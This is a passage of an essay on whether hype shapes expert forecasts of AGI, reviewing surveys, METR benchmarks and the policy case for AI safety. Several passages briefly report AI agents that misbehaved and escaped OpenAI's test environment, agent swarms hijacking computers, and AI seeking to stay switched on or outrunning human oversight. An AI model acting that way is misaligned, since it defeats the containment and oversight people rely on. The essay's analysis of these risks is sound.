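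No earlier wave of AI had nearly as many users. ChatGPT reached 100 million within about two months of its release, according to Bareis. In 1958 the public could only read about the perceptron, and the buyers of expert systems were large firms. Hundreds of millions of people can now try the technology themselves, which makes it harder to pass off a carefully prepared demonstration as a general ability. It is still possible, because users learn little about whether a chatbot can do a whole job by asking it everyday questions.

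The comparison fails most clearly on benchmark progress. After ten years of work on machine translation, ALPAC pointed out that new translations were less readable than those from the 1954 demonstration. By contrast, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold from one flagship model to the next under identical conditions. Earlier programs also did only one task each, such as playing checkers or, in R1's case, configuring computers, whereas a single LLM can write code, translate and prove theorems.

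An older mistake, which the 1982 Fortune article called the "first-step fallacy," could still apply. People see a simple program work and suppose that they are already on the way to real intelligence. In the 1960s, methods that worked on small puzzles failed on larger problems. LLMs have passed well beyond that point, but there may be a similar gap between closed puzzles and ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness but did much less well on office tasks. Whether this gap closes is an empirical question that can't be settled by the history of checkers programs.

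The sources of money have also changed. Governments paid for most AI research in the 1950s and 1960s, so a report by one committee or one mathematician could do enormous damage. Much of the money now comes from private investors and large technology companies. No single report could stop them all, but they could all lose confidence at the same time. In Hendrix's discussion, Belsunces Gonçalves argued that venture capital depends on hype and that AI can't earn back what investors have put in. He also said that almost half of US GDP in 2025 depended on AI or was related to it, but he gave no source, and the figure is far too high for a share of the economy's output. His general point about dependence on investors is stronger, because training new models is expensive and a company that needs outside money to do it is more exposed to a change in investors' mood than one that can pay for it from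 sales.

The record gives good reason to distrust the dates in today's AGI forecasts, since experts with the best view of the field have been wrong by decades, but it is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Muehlhauser's collection has only five forecasts by AI's founders from before 1971, the boom of the 1980s was mostly about something other than AGI, and two or three episodes are weak evidence for a general rule. In April 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT came out, Conversable Economist also conceded that past overoptimism doesn't prove present optimism unfounded, but judged that machines were still a "considerable distance" from Simon's general problem-solver.

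Sceptics have also been wrong about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he once thought people he knew were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. Several of them are now prominent in the field, and he thinks their bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. His example is also affected by survivorship, because people who bet their careers on the Fifth Generation get little attention. Still, sceptics could also have replied "they always say that" in 2015, and those who relied on that reply missed most of what happened next.

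A crash in AI investment would not settle whether AGI is near. Neural networks kept improving even when almost nobody would fund them, and the internet kept spreading after internet stocks collapsed. A crash would probably slow progress, because computing power costs money, but existing models would still work and any dangers they pose would remain.

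## What do experts believe about when AGI will come, and has hype moved them?

The heads of leading AI companies tend to expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) on a report by the Forecasting Research Institute. Wider groups of researchers expect it later, mostly in the 2040s or around 2050, though rewording the question can shift their answer by half a century.

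### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimate how likely this is by various dates, assuming science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts combines their answers into a single curve, and the headline date is the year the curve reaches 50%. It also asks some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

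AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates from the latest round.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
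| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some later publications give 2060 for tasks in the 2022 survey.)

The two questions should get almost the same answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large.

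The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, the 774 people who got the occupations question had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Whatever the cause, writers can accurately cite the same survey for either 2042 or 2098, depending on whether they want AGI to seem close or remote.

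In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found a similar sensitivity. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and an even chance that they could do 99% within 50 years. A definition of AGI that requires a machine to do "all" human work therefore gives a much later date than one that requires "most".

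The AI Impacts dates also depend on how thousands of individual guesses are combined. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a report in which Tom Adamczewski reworks the 2023 data and shares code that anyone can use to try a different method.

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The results were also 21 months old when they came out in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought before they had seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra.

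### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about AGI under a demanding definition. To count as AGI, a system on the market would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

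The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI in this sense exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Because of the condition, these experts' answers imply that AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are medians from separate questions. Even so, a one-in-five chance within 13 years does not amount to a consensus that AGI is remote.

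These figures are the panelists' predictions of a future vote among themselves, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. A similar question led to an error in the institute's first report, in 2025. The panelists had estimated what share of them would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Their average answer was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different, because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute corrected the wording after a forum user called titotal pressed the point. Wladawsky-Berger repeats the uncorrected version.

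The experts also disagree a good deal, which the median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the panel's 2025 forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems, a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

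### Doubts about present methods

People who call AGI forecasts hype often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI.

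The 76% figure reflects a judgement about a method and implies no date. Someone who expects a new method to appear in the 2030s can agree with the 76% and also with AI Impacts' date of 2042. "Unlikely" is also vague, since one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for 30%. The respondents answered before spring 2025, so they had not seen the models that have since made the fastest gains. The result is good evidence that most researchers in early 2025 did not share the confidence of companies spending heavily on larger models, but it doesn't show that they thought AGI was decades away.

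The same survey included questions about hype. According to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, 79% of respondents agreed that public perceptions of AI's abilities are unrealistic, 90% that this gap hinders research, and 74% that hype drives research. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on this topic, notes that only 36% of respondents chose to answer its questions, which is about 170 of the 475. Researchers annoyed by hype were presumably more likely to choose them. Respondents were also judging other people's perceptions, and nobody asked them whether hype had affected their own forecasts.

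Researchers in a newer poll gave very short timelines but had the same doubts about methods. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after OpenAI announced the "AGI era". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI was already here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views.

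Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. That definition is much easier to satisfy than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. With 103 respondents, each percentage could also be off by almost ten points even if the sample were random. The poll can't support the claim that expert opinion shifted after the Astra launch.

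### Forecasts against measured progress

The clearest check on recent forecasts comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

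On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected in eight months, and it had already passed the public's forecast for the whole year.

The experts' prediction implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes faster growth. In early 2026 two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. At those rates, the 80% horizon would grow from Mythos's level to eight hours by about the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expects it to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

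METR's measurements may soon be unable to settle who is right. At the easier standard of 50% success, METR estimates Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Until it has longer tasks, a faster or slower trend above that level would be hard to detect.

A time horizon on software tasks also does not translate directly into a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project uses it mainly to forecast a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would also have to outperform lawyers, managers and accountants, whose work often has no automatic test of success. Astra's results showed a similar gap between closed puzzles and office work. Experts can therefore underestimate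 progress on benchmarks and still be right about when AGI will come, or even expect it too soon.

### Have experts responded to hype or to results?

The largest shift in the AI Impacts series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date for tasks became about 12 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Between those surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and AI became front-page news.

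Either hype or learning could have produced this shift. A researcher has learned from a result if the result itself justifies her new forecast and she would have made the same change without the publicity. Hype has moved her if what people were saying led her to change her forecast more than the evidence warrants. GPT-4 could do things that many researchers had not expected for years, so some revision was reasonable. But GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 to much less publicity, and the forecast date for tasks moved only two years between 2016 and 2022. This could mean that publicity affected forecasts, or that the later models were much better.

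Over a longer period, the dates look surprisingly stable. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' latest date, 2042, is in the same decade. If a dozen years of growing hype had simply pulled experts' dates closer, one would expect a bigger difference.

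However, the earlier poll had an unusual sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of its 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most likely to respond. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. A more typical sample in 2012 might well have given later dates, in which case opinion has shifted more than the comparison suggests.

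### How hype could reach experts

Money is the most obvious way that hype could influence experts. If grants and jobs go to people who work on LLMs, researchers have a reason to work on LLMs and speak well of their prospects. Thais argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that inflated ideas of what AI can do may artificially narrow the directions of research. The 74% in the AAAI survey who said that hype drives research seem to agree. But a researcher can join a fashionable project without believing that it will lead to AGI, and those who work on unfashionable methods have a financial reason to play down LLMs.

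The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, whose reputations depend on being accurate, expected AGI three years earlier than its AI experts did, and the eight-hour software milestone two years earlier. These gaps are small, but if money were the main influence on forecasts, people without a career in AI should give later dates than the experts. The result therefore counts against the idea that experts as a group exaggerate because they profit from it. It doesn't rule out an effect on particular people, and superforecasters also read the news, so hype could have influenced them too.

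Hype can also affect where people work. People who think AGI is near have more reason to join a company trying to build it than people who think the idea is silly. The companies would then be full of people who expect AGI soon, even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a comparable pattern among conferences, where attendees of a meeting on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of two general AI conferences.

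Separating this kind of selection from real changes of mind requires questioning the same people twice. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, and it went from two conferences in 2016 to six conferences and journals in its latest round, so a difference in who answered could account for part of the change in its results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. It used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

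Some people changed their minds, but not by much, and 74% of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The small change among the public suggests that headlines were not the main cause. Members of the public saw the same headlines as the experts and had less technical knowledge with which to discount them, so their forecasts should have moved at least as much. Someone who thinks hype moved the forecasts could reply that experts follow AI news more closely and so are more exposed to hype.

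Experts may also defer to insiders. Employees of AI companies use new models before outsiders can, so if they become more confident that AGI is near, outsiders have some reason to become more confident too. Deferring to insiders is closer to learning than to being swayed by hype, as long as they have seen what they claim to have seen. But until the company releases the model or lets independent testers use it, outsiders can't easily tell a rumour about a real breakthrough from one that helps to raise money.

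Most experts show little sign of deferring much to AI companies. The institute's median date of 2050 is more than 20 years later than the dates that company heads give, though part of that difference must come from its stricter definition. The AI Futures forecasters, whose timelines are much shorter than the panel's, cited public evidence when they shortened them further: a new version of METR's test, results for three recently tested models, and a faster trend. Anyone who thinks they overreacted can check those figures, which would be impossible if the forecasters had relied on a conversation with somebody at OpenAI.

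The last route is the news media, which favor extreme opinions over moderate ones. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 1% (Yann LeCun). A reader who sees only these two would not guess that the median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Such coverage distorts the public's picture of expert opinion more than it distorts expert opinion itself. It could still affect experts, because a specialist in computer vision may learn about progress in language models from the same newspapers as everyone else, though she can check what they report by reading the research papers or trying the model.

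### Field's reading test

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, comes closest to directly testing whether rhetoric changes experts' views. Field asked them to rate nine statements about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned short text. One text was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AGI within a few years. Another was by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, and a third was Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies in general. A comparison group read a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

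Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the emotional essay had much the same effect as the magazine article. Several respondents were scornful. One objected that extending Moore's law far enough would imply transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow.

The test is weak evidence against the idea that experts are easy to sway. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal, so Field could have detected only a large effect. One short passage is also a poor substitute for years of announcements, investment and colleagues' opinions. Most of the statements were about risk. Only one was about whether AGI was too far away to worry about, and none had participants estimate a date.

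The survey is more informative about what experts know. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. It is one of the basic arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and just 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents were more familiar with the more general problem of AI alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue human values and interests, and 47% knew it at least fairly well.

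People who knew the safety concepts better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23 for instrumental convergence, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers, which could explain the link. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

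Before the reading, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both, so some experts who think AGI is far away still think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

None of these studies isolates the effect of hype on experts. That would require comparing experts who had seen the same results but different amounts of publicity, and ChatGPT brought new results and publicity to everyone at once. Past forecasts offer an indirect test, because experts influenced by hype should overestimate progress. By May 2026, the record on METR's software tasks was close to what the median expert had expected for the end of the year, so that forecast shows no sign of being too high. Hype could still have made experts' AGI dates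 too early, but those forecasts can't be scored for decades unless AGI arrives first.

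## Does the case for AI safety depend on AGI being near?

Part of the case for AI safety depends on AGI being near. A long pause in AI development is hard to justify unless dangerous AI is fairly likely to arrive soon, but cheap research and better security for today's systems can be worth paying for even if AGI is fifty years away. People on both sides often treat "AI safety" as a single package and assume that the case for all of it depends on the forecast.

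The argument from nearness to urgency has four premises and a conclusion:

1. LLMs, or systems built on them, will lead to AGI.
2. AGI will arrive soon.
3. AGI will be dangerous unless people prepare for it.
4. Preparation will take longer than the time left.
5. Governments and companies should therefore act now.

### Will LLMs lead to AGI?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. He argues that a system trained mostly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and that it lacks the lasting memory and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey also doubted that more computing power and data would turn current models into AGI. If LeCun is right, forecasts of AGI that extend the trend in LLMs have little basis.

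His opponents can point to the method's progress so far. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that in only four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But a programmer can run code and see at once whether it works, which isn't possible for most human work.

A better reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on LLMs becoming AGI. Another kind of system with the same abilities would raise the same problems, and LeCun is trying to build one. LLMs that are good at programming and mathematics might also help researchers develop such a system. His view of LLMs is therefore much stronger evidence against AGI being near than against it being dangerous. OKDIARIO's *Preocupación entre los científicos* notes that he has also publicly rejected apocalyptic accounts as exaggerated,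 but that claim requires a separate argument.

### Will AGI come soon?

People who work in AI have often been wrong about when advances would come, including in recent years. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk recalls a 2017 conversation with someone now very famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed out of the window at a green field and said that in eighteen months robots would be building skyscrapers there.

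Those who expect AGI soon reply that progress sped up in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation of AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, a version of I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a machine that designs a better machine. The newsletter Big Technology objects that recursive self-improvement is still a research goal, not an inevitability. Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from inside the companies, so outsiders can't easily check it.

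The argument needs only a substantial chance that AGI is near, so it holds even if there is a lot of doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a very demanding definition of AGI, gave answers that imply a chance of about one in five by 2039. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, but concludes that people should plan for rapid progress anyway.

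### Would it be dangerous?

Gopal's *Taming ‘unsupervised children’* summarises the case made by Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that fears of rogue AI agents are overblown. Martin compares the agents that have misbehaved so far to talented, unsupervised children who find new ways to do what they were told. He thinks rigorously applying long-established security principles will contain them. He also recalls earlier alarms that came to nothing, such as hackers' claim to the US Senate that they could crash the internet in minutes.

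Gopal answers that METR, which investigated the most serious incident, found that the agents did not always obey. Martin's condition is also hard to meet. OpenAI knows a great deal about computer security, yet its closed test environment failed to contain its own agents.

The disagreement is about much more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that the risk from current models is low, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. He nonetheless puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He worries that companies will hand AI development over to AI systems, and that progress will then outrun human oversight and produce systems far more intelligent than people but without human values. Martin and Hubinger could agree about every incident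 so far and still disagree about whether methods that contain a weak system would contain a strong one. Experiments on today's models can provide hints, but nobody can test this directly until the stronger system exists.

### Is there enough time to prepare?

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI helps with the research. Neither side has much evidence about how long this kind of preparation takes, because nobody has ever finished it.

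Another objection, best stated by Amodei himself, is that preparing early achieves little. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could explain what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds today's models far more informative.

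This is plausible for laboratory research but less so for laws, treaties and ways of checking that companies keep their promises, since governments can begin work on those before a dangerous model exists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei partly conceding this when he says that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly.

### Which appeals rely on nearness?

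The best-known appeals for AI safety differ a good deal in how much they depend on AGI being near, and some don't depend on it at all. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability and, as TRT World's *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI* points out, no detail of the threat. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 could sign it without contradiction. But a statement this broad doesn't help a government decide how much to spend, or when.

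Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. His argument depends on AGI being possible and on preparation taking a long time, but not on AGI being near.

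Russell also helped with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that had gathered 27,565 signatures by early May that year. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter contains no forecast of AGI. Its main argument is that existing systems were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" while nobody, including their creators, could reliably understand or control them.

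Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that the institute was assuming AGI would come "sooner than many expected". It also said that readers who thought AGI was hype could still support the letter, because malicious people could already misuse AI. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead.

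That answer works for about half of the letter. Auditing, liability for harm, and watermarks that help people recognise AI output all make sense without AGI. But the pause applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so existing models would have stayed in use. It was justified only if the next few models were likely to be considerably more dangerous, which is a claim about how soon the danger would arrive, even though it doesn't mention AGI. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the first work cited in the letter's footnotes, called the letter "dripping with AI hype", according to TRT World.

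The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, from 28 July 2026, relies on nearness more cautiously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The full text, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't mention AGI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but he signed because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

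By one rough count, which took company sizes from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The views of the rest can't be inferred from these figures, since people have many reasons not to sign a public letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi defends the soft wording because it let people with very different estimates ask for the same thing.

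Amodei's essay of 12 September openly depends on AGI being near. He cites the speed-up in AI research and the July break-in at Hugging Face, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. If AI progress stalled in 2027, the evaluators would still be useful, but the limits on progress would have little purpose.

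Other warnings from the same month also depend on short timelines. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

*AI 2027* depends the most on AGI being near. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast" that goes year by year and eventually month by month. If the events don't happen by the dates it gives, the forecast is wrong, though a similar chain of events could still happen later.

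### How much of a slowdown?

The conclusion of the urgency argument, "act now", could mean funding a few researchers or banning a technology worldwide. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei used his follow-up essay of 30 November to propose a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". By contrast, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

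Lifland's group modelled the effect of the waiting period if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model. In their median estimate, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. If companies kept to that version throughout, the group estimates that the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These results depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that the proposed measures are small compared with the danger Amodei describes.

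In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, harshly criticises the 14 days. He imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Amodei seemed at first to suggest slowing to 50, but Häggström now thinks 85 is closer. Häggström himself would stop the car. The comparison suits people who don't know the exact date of AGI, since a driver who can't see the edge has as much reason to stop as one who knows it is close. But the driver does know that the canyon is nearby. Stopping would make little sense if it might be a thousand kilometres away, so Häggström's argument also depends on AGI being near, though not on knowing the date.

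### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows where the date matters. Suppose that a safety measure is worth its cost C if

p × q × r × D > C

where p is the chance that AGI comes before preparations are complete, q is the chance of a catastrophe if it does, r is the share of that risk that the measure removes, and D is the loss in a catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented. Let q be 0.05 and r be 0.2. For someone who thinks AGI is near and sets p at 0.5, the measure is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 × D, or 0.005 D. For someone who thinks it is far off and sets p at 0.05, it is worth 0.0005 D. Now compare a research programme that costs 0.0001 D with a pause that costs 0.002 D.

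| Measure | Cost | Worth at p = 0.5 | Worth at p = 0.05 | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 0.0001 D | 0.005 D | 0.0005 D | 1% |
| Pause | 0.002 D | 0.005 D | 0.0005 D | 20% |

The research programme passes in both cases, but the pause passes only if AGI is likely to come before people are ready. Two people who disagree completely about timelines should therefore both be willing to fund the research, and should disagree only about the pause. *Pacing the Frontier* is closer to the research programme, because preparing to slow down requires giving up far less than slowing down does.

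The answer depends on q and r as well as on dates. If q is 0.0005 instead of 0.05, even the research programme fails at p = 0.5. LeCun believes that AI doesn't threaten human survival, which is in effect a belief that q is tiny, and this justifies his opposition more than his belief that AGI is far off. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 pause amounts to saying that r was close to zero at the time.

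The example is much simplified. It uses the same r for both measures and leaves out that a pause would also lower p by allowing more time to prepare.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows any of these numbers. Big Technology calls the risk of human extinction from AI "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical, though it also says that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise. The Indian Express's *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* notes that there is no empirical method for calculating the probability of extinction from an intelligence that doesn't exist yet. Soares's bridge comparison is therefore misleading, since engineers can estimate a bridge's risk from records of real bridges and collapses.

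Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. If p, q and r are each three times too high, the product is 27 times too high. The research programme would still pass at p = 0.5, where its worth would fall to about 0.00019 D, but not at p = 0.05. Inputs this uncertain can't settle whether a measure passes, but the formula can still show which disagreement matters for which measure. Someone who refuses to use numbers still has to make the same comparison, but less openly.

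A very large D causes a different problem. If D includes the lives of everyone who might ever be born, the losses from almost any precaution are a tiny fraction of it, and a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe could justify a worldwide ban or even a war to enforce one. Philosophers call an extreme version of this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager about belief in God.

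The best defence is to apply the same standard to the harms a pause could do. A pause would delay the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. It could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful developer. When both sides of the comparison contain enormous numbers, the size of D can't decide the question, and the answer depends on how likely each outcome is.

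### If AGI is far off, can safety wait?

Showing that AGI is far away removes one reason to act on safety but doesn't affect any others. It therefore doesn't justify the conclusion, which some critics draw, that safety can wait.

The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, who said in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars would be silly to work on now because it would develop slowly and visibly, over many generations, and the settlers would have plenty of time to respond. The comparison therefore works only if trouble with AI would also be gradual and easy to see coming, which people who worry about recursive self-improvement deny.

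Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison fits better now than it did in 2015, since several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AGI. The asteroid comparison is weaker because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what it would take to deflect it, while someone who works on AI safety decades ahead may be preparing for the wrong kind of machine. A researcher who had spent the 1980s making expert systems safe would have learned little that applies to LLMs.

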